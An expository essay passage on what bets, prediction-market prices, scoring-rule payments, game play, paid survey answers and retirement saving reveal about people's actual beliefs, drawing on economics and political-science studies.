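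In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2005), Manski imagined a large number of traders who care only about their average winnings and are each too small to move the price. Each has a fixed budget, unrelated to their beliefs, and spends all of it. They buy Yes contracts if their credence is above the price *q*, and No contracts, which cost 1 − *q*, if it is below. Suppose a share *s* of the traders buy Yes. For every dollar in the combined budget, they get *s*/*q* Yes contracts, and the other traders get (1 − *s*)/(1 − *q*) No contracts. Every Yes contract needs a No contract on the other side, so the two numbers must be equal:

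*s*/*q* = (1 − *s*)/(1 − *q*), so *s* = *q*.

A price of 0.7 would therefore mean that 70% of the traders have a credence above 0.7, but those credences could all be 0.71 or all be 1. At a price of *q*, a fraction *q* of the traders buy Yes. The average credence is lowest if the Yes buyers are barely above the price and everyone else is at 0, which makes it *q* × *q*, or *q*². It is highest if the Yes buyers are certain and everyone else is barely below the price, which makes it *q* + (1 − *q*) × *q*, or 2*q* − *q*². A price of 0.5 is compatible with any average between 0.25 and 0.75, and a price of 0.9 with any between 0.81 and 0.99.

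Few people bet everything they have, though. Wolfers and Zitzewitz showed that if all traders have logarithmic utility, the price equals their average credence, weighted by wealth. Each trader buys a number of contracts proportional to their wealth multiplied by *p* − *q* (their credence minus the price), with a negative number meaning No contracts, so purchases of Yes and No balance only at that average. Suppose all traders are equally rich, half are certain that an event won't happen, and the other half have a credence just over 0.5. Manski's traders would set a price of about 0.5, while traders with logarithmic utility would set a price equal to the average credence, about 0.25.

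The price and the average differ for other degrees of risk aversion, but usually not by much. When Wolfers and Zitzewitz simulated traders whose credences were spread over ten percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the average. The gap grew when traders disagreed more, and when the price was close to 0 or 1. On the night before the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and about 62% of people in polls thought he was more likely to win than John Kerry. Wolfers and Zitzewitz assumed that the traders' beliefs resembled the public's and calculated the average credence that would fit both numbers. It ranged from 0.54 to 0.59, depending on their further assumptions.

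Wolfers and Zitzewitz call Manski's model a worst case, and they seem to be right. But their evidence suggests that it's hard to infer a single bettor's credence from a stake. They compared the prices of contracts on American football games with the probabilities given by entrants in a forecasting contest, and found that a risk aversion of about 5 fitted best. A similar comparison for the stock market suggested 1 or 2. They didn't regard either estimate as reliable. The woman who stakes a third of her wealth has a credence of 0.50 if her risk aversion is 1, and 0.99 if it is 5. In a market, errors about risk aversion largely cancel out because cautious people are betting on both sides.

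The economist Alex Tabarrok thought Manski had missed the point, and replied in *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He argued that supporters of prediction markets claim only that prices are good predictors, which Manski hadn't challenged. That is a fair defense of the markets as forecasting tools. But a good forecast isn't necessarily anyone's belief, so Manski's objection still matters to anyone who wants to know what the traders think.

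### Contracts that settle years later

All these calculations assume that the bet pays out soon. A contract ties up the buyer's money until it settles, and the buyer could have invested it elsewhere. If other investments pay 4% a year, a guaranteed dollar in nine years is worth 1/1.04⁹, or about 70 cents, today. Someone certain that an event will not happen in the next nine years should therefore pay no more than about 70 cents for a No contract. A Yes and a No contract together cost about $1, so a few enthusiasts could keep the Yes price at 30 cents and no one would find it worthwhile to bet against them.

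In a Polymarket market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, No traded at around 96 cents for months (Gebele and Matthes, *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, 2026). Read as a probability, that price implies that traders gave the Second Coming a 4% chance. But a buyer at 96 cents would earn only about 4.2% for locking up the money for most of a year, so we would also expect this price from traders who were certain it wouldn't happen.

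Gebele and Matthes measured how common the problem is, using 154,298 daily prices of at least 90 cents from 4,273 Polymarket markets. These contracts paid out more often than their prices implied, and the gap was about three percentage points wider for every additional 180 days left until settlement. Correcting for the delay removed between 48% and 88% of this widening, depending on how they estimated the correction. They based it on the highest prices in the data, which they assumed belonged to contracts that were almost certain to pay. If some of those outcomes were in doubt, the correction is too large.

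Both exchanges now pay interest, which should reduce the distortion. Kalshi started in October 2024, and in December 2026 was paying 3.50% a year on cash and open positions to US users with an average balance of at least $250. Polymarket started in September 2025 and pays 4.00%, but only in markets it selects, which in March 2026 included the 2028 presidential election and whether Vladimir Putin would leave office before 2027. If Kalshi kept its rate at 3.50% while other investments paid 4%, a contract certain to pay $1 in nine years would be worth about 96 cents instead of 70. But both exchanges can change their rates at any time, and many traders could expect to earn more than 4% in the stock market.

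Interest on positions is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect on contracts lasting many years. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) simulated a market with language models as the traders and found that interest recovered about 83% of the accuracy lost when settlement was moved from four days away to two years. Until there is similar evidence from real markets, it is safer to adjust a long-dated price for the delay before reading it as a credence.

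### How accurate the prices are

2026 studies of these markets generally find that events with higher prices happen more often, but that cheap contracts cost too much. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) analyzed 313,972 Kalshi prices from about the last ten days before each market closed. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average, while contracts above 50 cents made a small profit. Economists call this pattern the *favorite–longshot bias*. The errors are small in absolute terms. A 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time is mispriced by only two percentage points, but its buyers lose 40% of their money on average.

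Buyers of these contracts may overestimate small probabilities, or they may know the odds are poor and enjoy the chance of a large win, and it is hard to tell which. Bürgi and colleagues reproduced the pattern by assuming that traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small chances. Mistaken beliefs are therefore enough to explain the pattern, but a taste for long shots might fit the same prices.

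The errors also vary by subject. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analyzed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that political prices were too close to 50%. On Kalshi, a political contract priced at 70 cents one week before settlement corresponded to a chance of roughly 83%. The average gap between price and frequency was 11.7 percentage points in politics and 0.8 in sports. Bürgi and colleagues, however, found a smaller bias in politics than in most other subjects. Le gave more weight to contracts with more money in them and included trades made months ahead, so a few large political markets and the delay before settlement could explain much of the difference.

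*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that in the national race for US president in 2024, every market-based forecast was more accurate than every poll-based model. But this was a single election, and state results tend to move together, so a forecaster who leaned toward the eventual winner for bad reasons would also have scored well. The same study found that Kalshi's markets on individual House districts, which ran for only six days and attracted little money, were less accurate.

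Polymarket has reported that its prices were on the correct side of 50% for 90.4% of markets one month before they settled. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, point out that 74% of its Yes/No markets end in No, so someone who always answered No would be right about three quarters of the time. For events that did happen, they found that prices one day before the first report were at 50% or more for only 56% of 208 geopolitical events, such as military strikes, but for all 51 central-bank decisions.

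The prices could have been right despite the 56%. If a hundred events each have a 30% chance, about thirty of them will happen, and this test would count them as failures even though 30 cents was the right price. The 56% does show that a low price the day before is weak reassurance that an event won't happen. Fan and colleagues also give an example of how easily a reader could misjudge what traders believe. A week before the US struck Iran on February 28, 2026, traders expected a strike but were unsure when it would come. A contract on a strike by December 31 cost 75 cents, while one on a strike by February 28 cost 20 cents. A reader who saw only the 20-cent price could have concluded that traders doubted there would be a strike at all.

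### Betting against a favorite

People who care about an event may turn down a bet even when it can't cost them anything. Supporters of a team or candidate could soften a defeat by betting on the other side, because they would win money if their own side lost. *Why You Should Bet Against Your Candidate*, a New York Times article by the psychologist Carey Morewedge, recommends this and calls such a bet an "emotional hedge".

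Many people won't bet against a candidate or team they support. Morewedge, Tang and Larrick (2016), in *Betting Your Favorite to Win*, ran six experiments with supporters of presidential candidates and of baseball, football, basketball and hockey teams. In two of the experiments, more than 45% of college sports fans turned down a free bet that would have paid them $5 if their team lost. An observer who assumed that fans cared only about money would have to conclude that those who turned down the bet were certain their team would win.

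Morewedge and colleagues concluded from their experiments that betting against the team would be an unwelcome sign to fans about their own loyalty, and that they refused when avoiding this was worth more to them than the money. Optimism didn't account for the refusals, and neither did a general dislike of hedging. The Journalist's Resource, which summarizes research for reporters, lists wishful thinking, superstition and moral objections among the things the researchers controlled for. If a fan who thinks the team has a 40% chance of losing turns down the free bet, which is worth $2 on average, then loyalty is worth at least $2 to that fan, and the refusal isn't evidence of whether the fan sincerely believes the 40% estimate.

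Supporters bet on their own side for similar reasons, so the amount bet on a candidate partly reflects how many people want that candidate to win. This matters less in a market if enough traders don't care who wins and will bet against the supporters.

### What a refusal to bet shows

Some economists treat refusing a bet as a sign that a person doesn't believe what they say. In a Twitter exchange that Econlib (2013) reprinted, someone asked why people who favor betting don't bet more. Bryan Caplan, an economist known for making public bets, replied that "getting wrong people to bet is like pulling teeth".

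Tabarrok had made a fuller case the year before, in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). Nate Silver, whose election model then gave Barack Obama a 75% to 80% chance of winning, had offered a critic a bet. The public editor of the New York Times, which published Silver's blog, objected. Tabarrok argued that the paper should require such bets. Someone who doesn't believe their own forecast expects to lose money by betting on it, so willingness to bet is a sign of honesty. Tabarrok also addressed the worry that a bet would give Silver a stake in the result. He pointed out that Silver should be willing to take either side at his stated odds, so the paper could choose his side at random and tell him which it was only after the election.

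Choosing the side of a bet at random removes the penalty for lying about a probability. Suppose a forecaster says 80% but believes 60%, and the bet is a ticket priced at 80 cents that pays $1 if the event happens. Given that 60% belief, the forecaster would expect to lose 20 cents on average by buying the ticket and gain 20 cents by selling it. If a coin toss decides between them, the expected result is zero, the same as for an honest forecaster. The dishonest forecaster should expect to lose money only if someone who knows better chooses the side. But then an honest forecaster could lose money too, because the person choosing may know something the forecaster doesn't.

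This worry is realistic. Fan and colleagues cite reports that six new Polymarket accounts made about $1.2 million from bets placed in the hours before the strike on Iran. On Kalshi, Bürgi and colleagues found that contracts bought by accepting someone else's offer lost 31% on average, while those bought by posting an offer lost about 10%. Some of that difference comes from fees and from accepting worse prices to trade at once, so it doesn't measure how much the other side knew. Still, someone who declines an offer may simply have noticed that accepting offers usually loses money.

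Trading costs alone can justify refusing a bet. In May 2025, Kalshi had a market on whether US consumer prices would rise by more than 0.3% in April. Yes cost 32 cents and No cost 72 cents, and buyers of either also paid a fee of 0.07 × price × (1 − price), or about 1.5 cents. Buying Yes was worthwhile only at a credence above about 0.34, and buying No only at a credence below about 0.27. Someone who sincerely put the chance at 30% should have rejected both.

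In a private bet, no exchange guarantees payment. Suppose someone who is 90% sure of a claim is offered fair odds for that credence, risking £90 to win £10. If they think there is a 10% chance that the other person won't pay, the bet's expected value is 0.9 × 0.9 × £10 − 0.1 × £90, a loss of 90p. Some people, like the puritan, also turn down bets because they dislike gambling.

A refusal to bet is therefore weaker evidence of insincerity when many sincere people would also refuse. Suppose that half of the people who make a bold claim believe it, and that when challenged to bet, 80% of the believers and 95% of the others refuse. Someone who refuses then has a 54% chance of being insincere, up only slightly from 50% before the challenge. Someone who accepts has an 80% chance of being sincere. If these numbers are roughly right, Tabarrok is right that accepting a bet is a good sign, but Caplan's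 difficulty in finding people to bet with is only weak evidence about whether they are wrong.

Refusing a bet is stronger evidence that a person doubts what they claim if they often bet on other subjects, the bet settles soon, and a third party holds the money. Better odds can also make a refusal stronger evidence. If someone claims to be 90% sure and turns down an even bet, neither fees nor a small risk of not being paid can explain it. But very generous odds may make an honest person more suspicious that the other side knows something they don't.

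## Experiments and surveys that set people's answers against paid choices

An experimenter can remove many of the reasons for refusing a bet that make real bets hard to interpret. In a laboratory, the money arrives the same day, and participants don't have to bet against someone who knows more than they do. The experimenter can also tell participants the true probability and check whether they report it. Economists call any procedure for getting someone to report a credence *elicitation*. They often pay people more for more accurate reports, hoping that this will make them careful and honest.

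### How to pay for an honest probability

The most obvious payment rule rewards exaggeration. Suppose an experimenter asks a man how likely it is to rain, and pays him £10 × *q* if it rains and £10 × (1 − *q*) if it stays dry, where *q* is the probability he reports. If he thinks the chance of rain is 80%, reporting 80% earns him £6.80 on average (0.8 × £8 + 0.2 × £2), but reporting 100% earns him the most, £8 on average.

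A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula under which someone who maximizes their expected payment does best by reporting their true credence. One widely used example is the quadratic rule, which deducts the square of the error. It pays £10 × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] if it rains and £10 × [1 − *q*²] if it doesn't. If the man's credence is *p*, his expected payment as a share of the £10 is

1 − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)².

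Only the last term depends on what he reports, and it is zero when *q* = *p*. If his credence is 0.8, he expects £8.40 from reporting it honestly, £8.30 from reporting 0.7 and £8.00 from reporting 1.

This rule amounts to a long series of small bets. If the man raises his report from 0.7 to 0.8, he gains 50p if it rains and loses £1.50 if it doesn't, which is worthwhile if his credence in rain is above 0.75. If he raises it again to 0.9, he gains another 30p or loses another £1.70, which is worthwhile only if his credence is above 0.85. His report shows where he stopped betting, so it can be misread in many of the same ways as a bet. For example, the woman with the war ticket had a credence in war of 1/3, but under this rule she should report 0.2, because she would value a dollar half as much in wartime.

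Risk aversion also pulls the report toward 0.5. An honest report of 0.8 pays £9.60 if it rains and £3.60 if it doesn't, while a report of 0.5 pays £7.50 either way. A risk-averse person may accept a slightly lower average payment to narrow the gap between the two outcomes. If their utility is the logarithm of the payment and they believe the chance of rain is 0.8, they do best by reporting about 0.70.

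That calculation assumes he ignores his other money. If he has £1,000 in the bank and his utility is the logarithm of everything he owns, he should report 0.799. So risk aversion can explain large distortions in small experiments only if participants think about the payment separately from the rest of their wealth.

Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, proposed a payment method that should work whatever someone's attitude to risk. The prize is fixed, and the participant's report affects only the chance of winning it. In the simplest version, the participant wins if the report's squared error is smaller than a random number between 0 and 1. If the man reports 0.7 and it rains, his squared error is 0.09, so he has a 91% chance of winning. His overall chance of winning follows the same formula as the expected payment above, so anyone who prefers a larger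 chance of the prize should report honestly. His attitude to risk doesn't matter, for the same reason as in Köszegi and Rabin's coin bet. The method doesn't help with the woman's problem, since the prize would still be worth less to her in a war.

These are the chances of winning for someone whose credence in rain is 0.8:

| Report | Chance of winning if it rains | Chance of winning if it stays dry | Overall chance |
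|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

### When people can see the incentives

Many economists adopted this rule, but it worked better when participants didn't know its details. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested it on undergraduates in Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, the experimenters picked a red or blue urn at random. They told participants the chance that the urn was red, such as 8 in 10, and then asked them how likely red was. Participants only had to repeat the number they had just read.

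The experimenters told everyone that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning the $8 prize. Four groups of about 60 people differed in what else they learned about the payments:

| What participants also learned | Wrong reports, all rounds | Wrong reports when the true chance was 50% | Wrong reports at other chances | Wrong reports that moved toward 50%, at other chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
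| Exact chance of winning for each report | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| A description of the procedure, without figures | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Nothing more | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

In the group that saw the exact chances of winning, wrong reports were off by an average of 17 percentage points, so most were not small slips. In that group, 15% gave the right number in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of the group that was never shown the chances. Another group started without the figures but saw, after each round, the chance of winning that their reports had earned. The share of their reports that were wrong rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

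The table of winning chances suggests why. When red has an 80% chance, lowering the report from 0.8 to 0.7 reduces the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. This lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, worth 8 cents, and it looks like a good trade to anyone who forgets that blue is much less likely. One participant correctly explained that staying near 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was, but an honest report would have given 84%.

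Danz and colleagues found no sign that more risk-averse people were more likely to misreport. They also asked 162 people to choose directly among the pairs of winning chances, without mentioning beliefs. When red had a 20% chance, 50.6% chose a pair more even than the best one. The payments seem to be the main problem, because people made similar mistakes when nobody asked them for a probability. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalyzed the original data and confirmed the pull toward 50%, but it didn't repeat the experiment.

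Misreporting of this kind can lead researchers to mistake a difference in beliefs for a difference in preferences. In 2007, Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund found that men were more likely to enter a competition than women who performed equally well, partly because the men were more confident of winning. Danz and colleagues repeated that study online with 147 students, paying them for their stated chances of winning. In the group that didn't see the exact payment figures, women put their chance of coming first 15 percentage points lower than men who had performed equally well, and controlling for confidence reduced the gender gap in entry from 26 points to 15. In the group that saw the figures, the confidence gap was only 4 points, which could easily be chance, and controlling for confidence didn't reduce the gap in entry. A researcher with only the second group's reports might have concluded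 that the women just liked competing less.

One response is to tell participants that honesty pays best and leave out the details. This worked fairly well in Pittsburgh, where 60 people were told nothing more and only one asked for the payment rule. But participants who don't know the rule have to trust the experimenter, so the promise works more like a request for honesty than a financial incentive. Researchers can also choose not to pay for accuracy at all. Danz and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which paid reports were better than unpaid ones. But when Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon compared the main methods online, the paid ones didn't always produce better data than simply asking, according to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of their work.

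Danz and colleagues suggest asking easier questions, such as which outcome is most likely or whether an outcome's chance is above 30%. The experimenter can then pay a prize for a correct answer, or make a wrong answer cost more than a small error on a sliding scale would. The answers are somewhat less precise, but many people may not have a precise credence to report.

### Saying what an opponent will do, then playing

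Several economists have asked people to state a belief and then make a choice that should depend on it. In a typical experiment, two players each choose one of three moves without seeing the other's choice. Each also states how likely the opponent is to make each move. Suppose a player's possible winnings, in points, are as follows:

| Player's move | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Center | Opponent plays Right |
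|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 20 | 50 | 90 |
| Middle | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| Bottom | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The player says there is a 60% chance of Left, a 30% chance of Center and a 10% chance of Right. Top would then earn 36 points on average, Middle 49 and Bottom 30, so Middle is the *best response* to the player's stated belief. Someone who chose at random would make the best response a third of the time.

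Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, had people play 14 games of this size. Players failed to make the best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games, as an earlier version of the paper had also reported (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker 2004). Rey-Biel (2009), in *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, found more agreement, with 67.2% of moves in ten games being best responses. Rey-Biel's games may have been easier to think through, because in many of them one player's gain was always the other's loss.

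Even so, about a third of the moves in Rey-Biel's games didn't fit the stated beliefs. Some of these players may have wanted something other than the most points for themselves. A cautious player might choose Bottom for the guaranteed 30, and a generous one might choose whatever helps the opponent. There are also possible explanations that don't involve such preferences.

Players may have reported their beliefs or chosen their moves carelessly. If two moves are worth nearly the same, even a small error in a reported probability can make the wrong one look best. Someone unsure what the opponent will do may also settle on one guess when reporting and another when moving, much like the survey respondents who gave a single number but had a range in mind. To test whether random error could explain the mismatches, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker fitted a statistical model to the reports and moves together.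 Even allowing for such error, they rejected the hypothesis that both came from the same beliefs.

Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker also found a pattern in the mismatches. Players paid more attention to the opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when choosing moves. In the example, a player who ignores those incentives might treat Left, Center and Right as equally likely, which makes Top the best move, with an average of about 53 points. When asked what the opponent will do, the same player may notice that Left is the opponent's most profitable move and give it a 60% chance. Misreporting of the kind seen in Pittsburgh is unlikely to explain this pattern, because it would presumably have pulled the stated probabilities toward equal thirds and made players seem to have thought less about the opponent.

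Many players, then, probably thought harder about the opponent when someone asked what they expected. But Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found that asking for beliefs mostly had no significant effect on later moves. Players may have worked out what the opponent would probably do and then chosen a move by some simpler method, such as looking for the row with the largest numbers. An observer who inferred beliefs from the moves would conclude that these players expected their opponents to move more or less at random, which contradicts what the players said. Asking for beliefs does change how people play in some other games, so the result may not hold generally.

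People seem to use their stated beliefs when they have time to learn. *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs* (Nyarko and Schotter, 2002) examined how people adjust their play over repeated rounds. Economists had usually inferred players' beliefs from the opponent's past moves, assuming that someone who has seen Left in seven of ten rounds will expect it about 70% of the time. Nyarko and Schotter asked players for their beliefs directly, and this greatly changed their estimates of how people learn. A model in which players respond to their stated beliefs also fitted the data better than one in which they repeat whatever has paid off, or one that combines the two kinds of learning.

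This makes it hard to argue that stated beliefs are unrelated to behavior. It seems more plausible that using a belief to choose a move takes effort or practice, and that people often don't manage it in an unfamiliar game. If so, a player's stated belief is better evidence of what they would conclude after thinking about the opponent, while their move better predicts what they will do next time without prompting.

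### Hedging between the report and the move

Paying people for both their stated belief and their move in a game can also make the two disagree. Suppose a woman has made a move that wins her £10 if her opponent cooperates and nothing otherwise. The experimenter also pays her up to £10, under the quadratic scoring rule, for stating the probability that her opponent will cooperate. She thinks the probability is 0.6.

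If she reports 0.6, she receives £18.40 in total if the opponent cooperates and £6.40 otherwise. If she reports 0.4, she receives £16.40 or £8.40. The lower report costs her 40p on average but works like insurance, paying her more when the game goes badly. If her utility is the logarithm of her total earnings, she should report about 0.42. She would then seem to believe that the opponent probably won't cooperate, even though she chose a move that pays only if the opponent does.

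Experimenters can prevent this by tossing a coin afterward to decide whether to pay for the report or for the move. She can never collect both payments, so she can't use one to insure the other. Danz and colleagues took a similar precaution by paying for only two of each participant's 30 reports, from different rounds. This prevents people from using one payment to insure another, but not from hedging within a single report, as many people in Pittsburgh did by moving their answers toward 50%.

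### Paying partisans for correct answers

The survey about the inauguration photographs suggested that some people give answers they don't believe in order to support their side. If so, paying them to be accurate should change their answers. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested this in national surveys of Americans in 2004 and 2008, while George W. Bush was president. They asked for figures such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of people without health insurance. Some respondents received $1 or $2 for each correct answer. A time limit on each question made it harder to look up the answers.

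Prior and colleagues measured bias as the share of answers that wrongly made the respondent's party look good minus the share that wrongly made it look bad. Without payment, these shares were 39.6% and 28.1% among partisans, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. With payment, the bias fell to 6.1 points, mostly because people got more answers right. John Bullock and colleagues published broadly similar findings the same year.

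People who changed their answers for money hadn't necessarily been lying. Someone who doesn't know the unemployment rate might guess that it's high because the other party is in power. The offer of a dollar may make them think of a better reason for a guess, just as a question about the opponent can make a player think harder. Prior and colleagues allow for this, but some of their evidence suggests that people were also holding back what they knew. People who knew more about politics gave more biased answers when there was no incentive, but not when there was one.

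Asking people to be accurate, without paying them, reduced the bias about as much as payment did. In 2008, a third of the sample read a message saying that the questions had right and wrong answers and asking them to answer as accurately as they could. Among people whose questions didn't mention Bush, the bias was 9.9 points with no incentive, 3.8 with payment and 3.4 with the message. The estimates are too imprecise to show which method worked better.

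### Does payment reveal a belief or buy an answer?

Researchers who pay for correct answers are paying for the answers they count as correct. Suppose a man is 70% confident that fraud won Joe Biden the 2020 US presidential election, but 95% sure that the researcher will mark this answer as wrong. If a correct answer pays $1, saying that there was no decisive fraud will earn him 95 cents on average, while saying what he thinks will earn him 5 cents. If he gives the answer that pays more, a researcher might wrongly conclude that he never believed fraud decided the election.

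This is less of a problem for questions about the economy. People have to know roughly what the official unemployment figure is to give an answer that a researcher will count as correct. But someone who distrusts official statistics could give that figure without believing it. The message in the 2008 survey may also have led such people to give the official figure, because it mentioned that the government collects these statistics. Payments and requests of this kind show that partisans know more about the official figures than they usually reveal, but they don't necessarily show that partisans believe those figures.

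In *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, Graham and Yair (2022) had people bet on events whose outcome nobody could dispute. Some of Trump's allies were predicting that evidence of fraud would keep him in office or return him to it. In November 2020, Graham and Yair asked Republicans who would be president on January 21, and 26.6% said Trump. The respondents then chose between two tickets for a $100 prize drawing, one valid only if Trump was president that day and the other only if Biden was. The Trump ticket was chosen by 20.9%. About a fifth of those who had predicted that Trump would stay in office therefore seem not to have thought it more likely than a Biden presidency.

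Each person had answered both questions in a row, so some may have chosen the Trump ticket just to be consistent. Graham and Yair ran a second study that avoided this problem in July 2021, when rumors were spreading that Trump would return to office by the end of August. They asked a random half of the respondents for a prediction and had the other half choose between tickets for a $500 drawing. Among Republicans, 14.9% of the first group predicted that he would return, and 14.5% of the second group chose the ticket that paid if he did. When the first group then chose tickets too, 13.8% of its Republicans picked that ticket. Graham and Yair concluded that more than 90% of the Republicans who predicted his return were sincere.

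Attitudes to risk shouldn't affect a choice between two tickets for the same prize, but the tickets were worth so little that the small difference in 2021 is weaker evidence of sincerity than it first appears. Nearly 4,900 people entered the $500 drawing, so even a ticket that was sure to be valid was worth only about 10 cents on average. Someone who thought Trump had a 20% chance of returning would give up about 6 cents by loyally choosing the ticket that was valid only if he did. The sports fans in Morewedge and colleagues' experiments turned down a free bet worth far more than that. Still, people may care more about the size of a prize than about the odds of winning it, and the $100 drawing did change some answers.

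Some of the predictions may also have been careless. Among Democrats, 7.6% predicted that Trump would return, and 8.3% of those who chose between tickets picked the one that paid if he did. Few Democrats would have answered this way to support Trump. If a similar share of Republicans answered carelessly, about half of the 14.9% didn't hold the belief, and offering a prize didn't reveal this.

The bets are also indirect evidence about belief in fraud. In the same survey, 55.0% of Republicans agreed that Biden won only because of fraud, far more than the share who predicted Trump's return. Most people who said the election was stolen therefore hadn't predicted his return, so a bet on it had no prediction of theirs to test.

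In their other tests, Graham and Yair asked about fraud directly. One was a *list experiment*, which lets people admit to a belief without revealing that they personally hold it. Everyone saw four statements and said how many they agreed with, but not which ones. Some people also saw a fifth statement, that Biden won only because of fraud. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who agree with that statement. By this measure, 52.7% of Republicans agreed, close to the 55.0% who agreed when asked openly. The margin of error on this comparison is about plus or minus ten points, so a moderate amount of insincerity is still possible.

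Asking people to set aside their feelings and say what they believed to be true made almost no difference. Letting them first say that electing Biden was the wrong decision also made almost no difference, though it should have reduced any temptation to use the fraud question to complain about the result. The published version, *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud* (2024), included a third request for honesty and again found that nearly everyone who said fraud had decided the election seemed to believe it. The tests have different weaknesses, so together they make widespread insincerity unlikely.

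This result doesn't hold for every political question. Graham and Yair list several studies that found insincere answers, including one by Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar in 2020, and others that didn't, including Adam Berinsky's in 2018. In *Trump's Big Lie*, a summary for a general audience, Graham wrote that polls exaggerate belief in misinformation on most issues and called the 2020 election a rare exception. Part of the exaggeration comes from people who are guessing, who can answer sincerely without being very confident.

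A bet between two tickets can't measure how confident people are, because someone who puts Trump's chance of returning at 51% should choose the same ticket as someone who is certain of it. Graham and Yair therefore had to ask people how sure they were about the fraud. About half of those who said fraud had decided the election were confident, while the rest thought it was probably true. The confident answers stayed stable when Graham and Yair asked again later, which is unusual for false political beliefs.

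## What saving and borrowing show about expected catastrophe

Retirement saving involves far more money than most experimenters can offer, and it pays off only for people who live long enough to spend it. In October 2026, Nate Soares, the president of a Berkeley nonprofit called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said on a podcast that he doesn't save for retirement. Soares thinks AI will probably kill everyone, and puts the chance that humanity has less than ten years left at "more than 50%". He has a 401(k), an American retirement account set up through an employer, from his time as an engineer at Google, but he hasn't paid into it for a decade (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*).

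This behavior fits what Soares says about AI, but the old account is weaker evidence than it sounds. He left Google in 2014, and people generally can't keep contributing to a former employer's 401(k). His not saving for retirement in any other way is stronger evidence, though the evidence for that is also his own statement. He has also left the old money in the account, while someone certain of dying within ten years could withdraw it, pay the income tax and the usual 10% early withdrawal penalty, and spend the rest. He stopped saving about ten years ago, so his original reason can't have been what he thinks about AI in 2026.

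### How much a pessimist should save

A simple model shows how much saving we should expect from someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely. Suppose a woman has a fixed sum to divide between spending now and spending later. She earns no interest and will have no other income. Her utility in each period is the logarithm of what she spends, and *s* is her credence that she will survive to spend her savings. If she saves a fraction *a* of the money, her expected utility, leaving out a constant, is

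log(1 − *a*) + *s* × log *a*.

Setting the derivative to zero gives *a* = *s*/(1 + *s*). She saves half if she is certain she will survive and a third if her credence in surviving is 0.5, so halving her credence reduces her saving by only a third. Interest wouldn't change these fractions, because with logarithmic utility it adds the same amount to her expected utility however much she saves.

More risk-averse people cut their saving even less, because they are more worried about surviving with nothing to spend. The table compares logarithmic utility, which has a risk aversion of 1, with a risk aversion of 3:

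| Credence in surviving to spend the savings | Share saved, risk aversion of 1 | Share saved, risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 47% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 32% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 18% |

Continued saving is therefore weak evidence that someone doesn't believe their own warnings. A cautious person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% saves nearly as much as one who expects none, so an observer would struggle to tell them apart. A commenter made this point on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, in reply to the question *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* (Annapurna, 2026). The commenter argued that even people who think they have an 80% chance of dying within two years should prepare for the chance that they live for decades.

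Saving less isn't clear evidence of pessimism either. The woman would also save a third if she were sure to survive but cared half as much about later spending as about present spending. Her choice shows only the product of her credence in surviving and her patience, much as the war ticket showed only the product of a credence and the value of money.

In this model nobody with any hope of surviving saves nothing, so it can't explain Soares. People usually expect some later income, though, such as a state pension or money they have already put away. Suppose a man has £100,000 now and expects another £50,000 later. With logarithmic utility, he saves

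(*s* × £100,000 − £50,000)/(1 + *s*),

or nothing if this is negative and he can't borrow. He saves £25,000 if he is sure to survive, and nothing if his credence in surviving is 0.5 or less. But if he expected £100,000 later instead of £50,000, he would save nothing even if he were sure to survive. Someone who thinks AI will soon make everybody rich therefore has as good a reason to stop saving as someone who thinks it will kill them.

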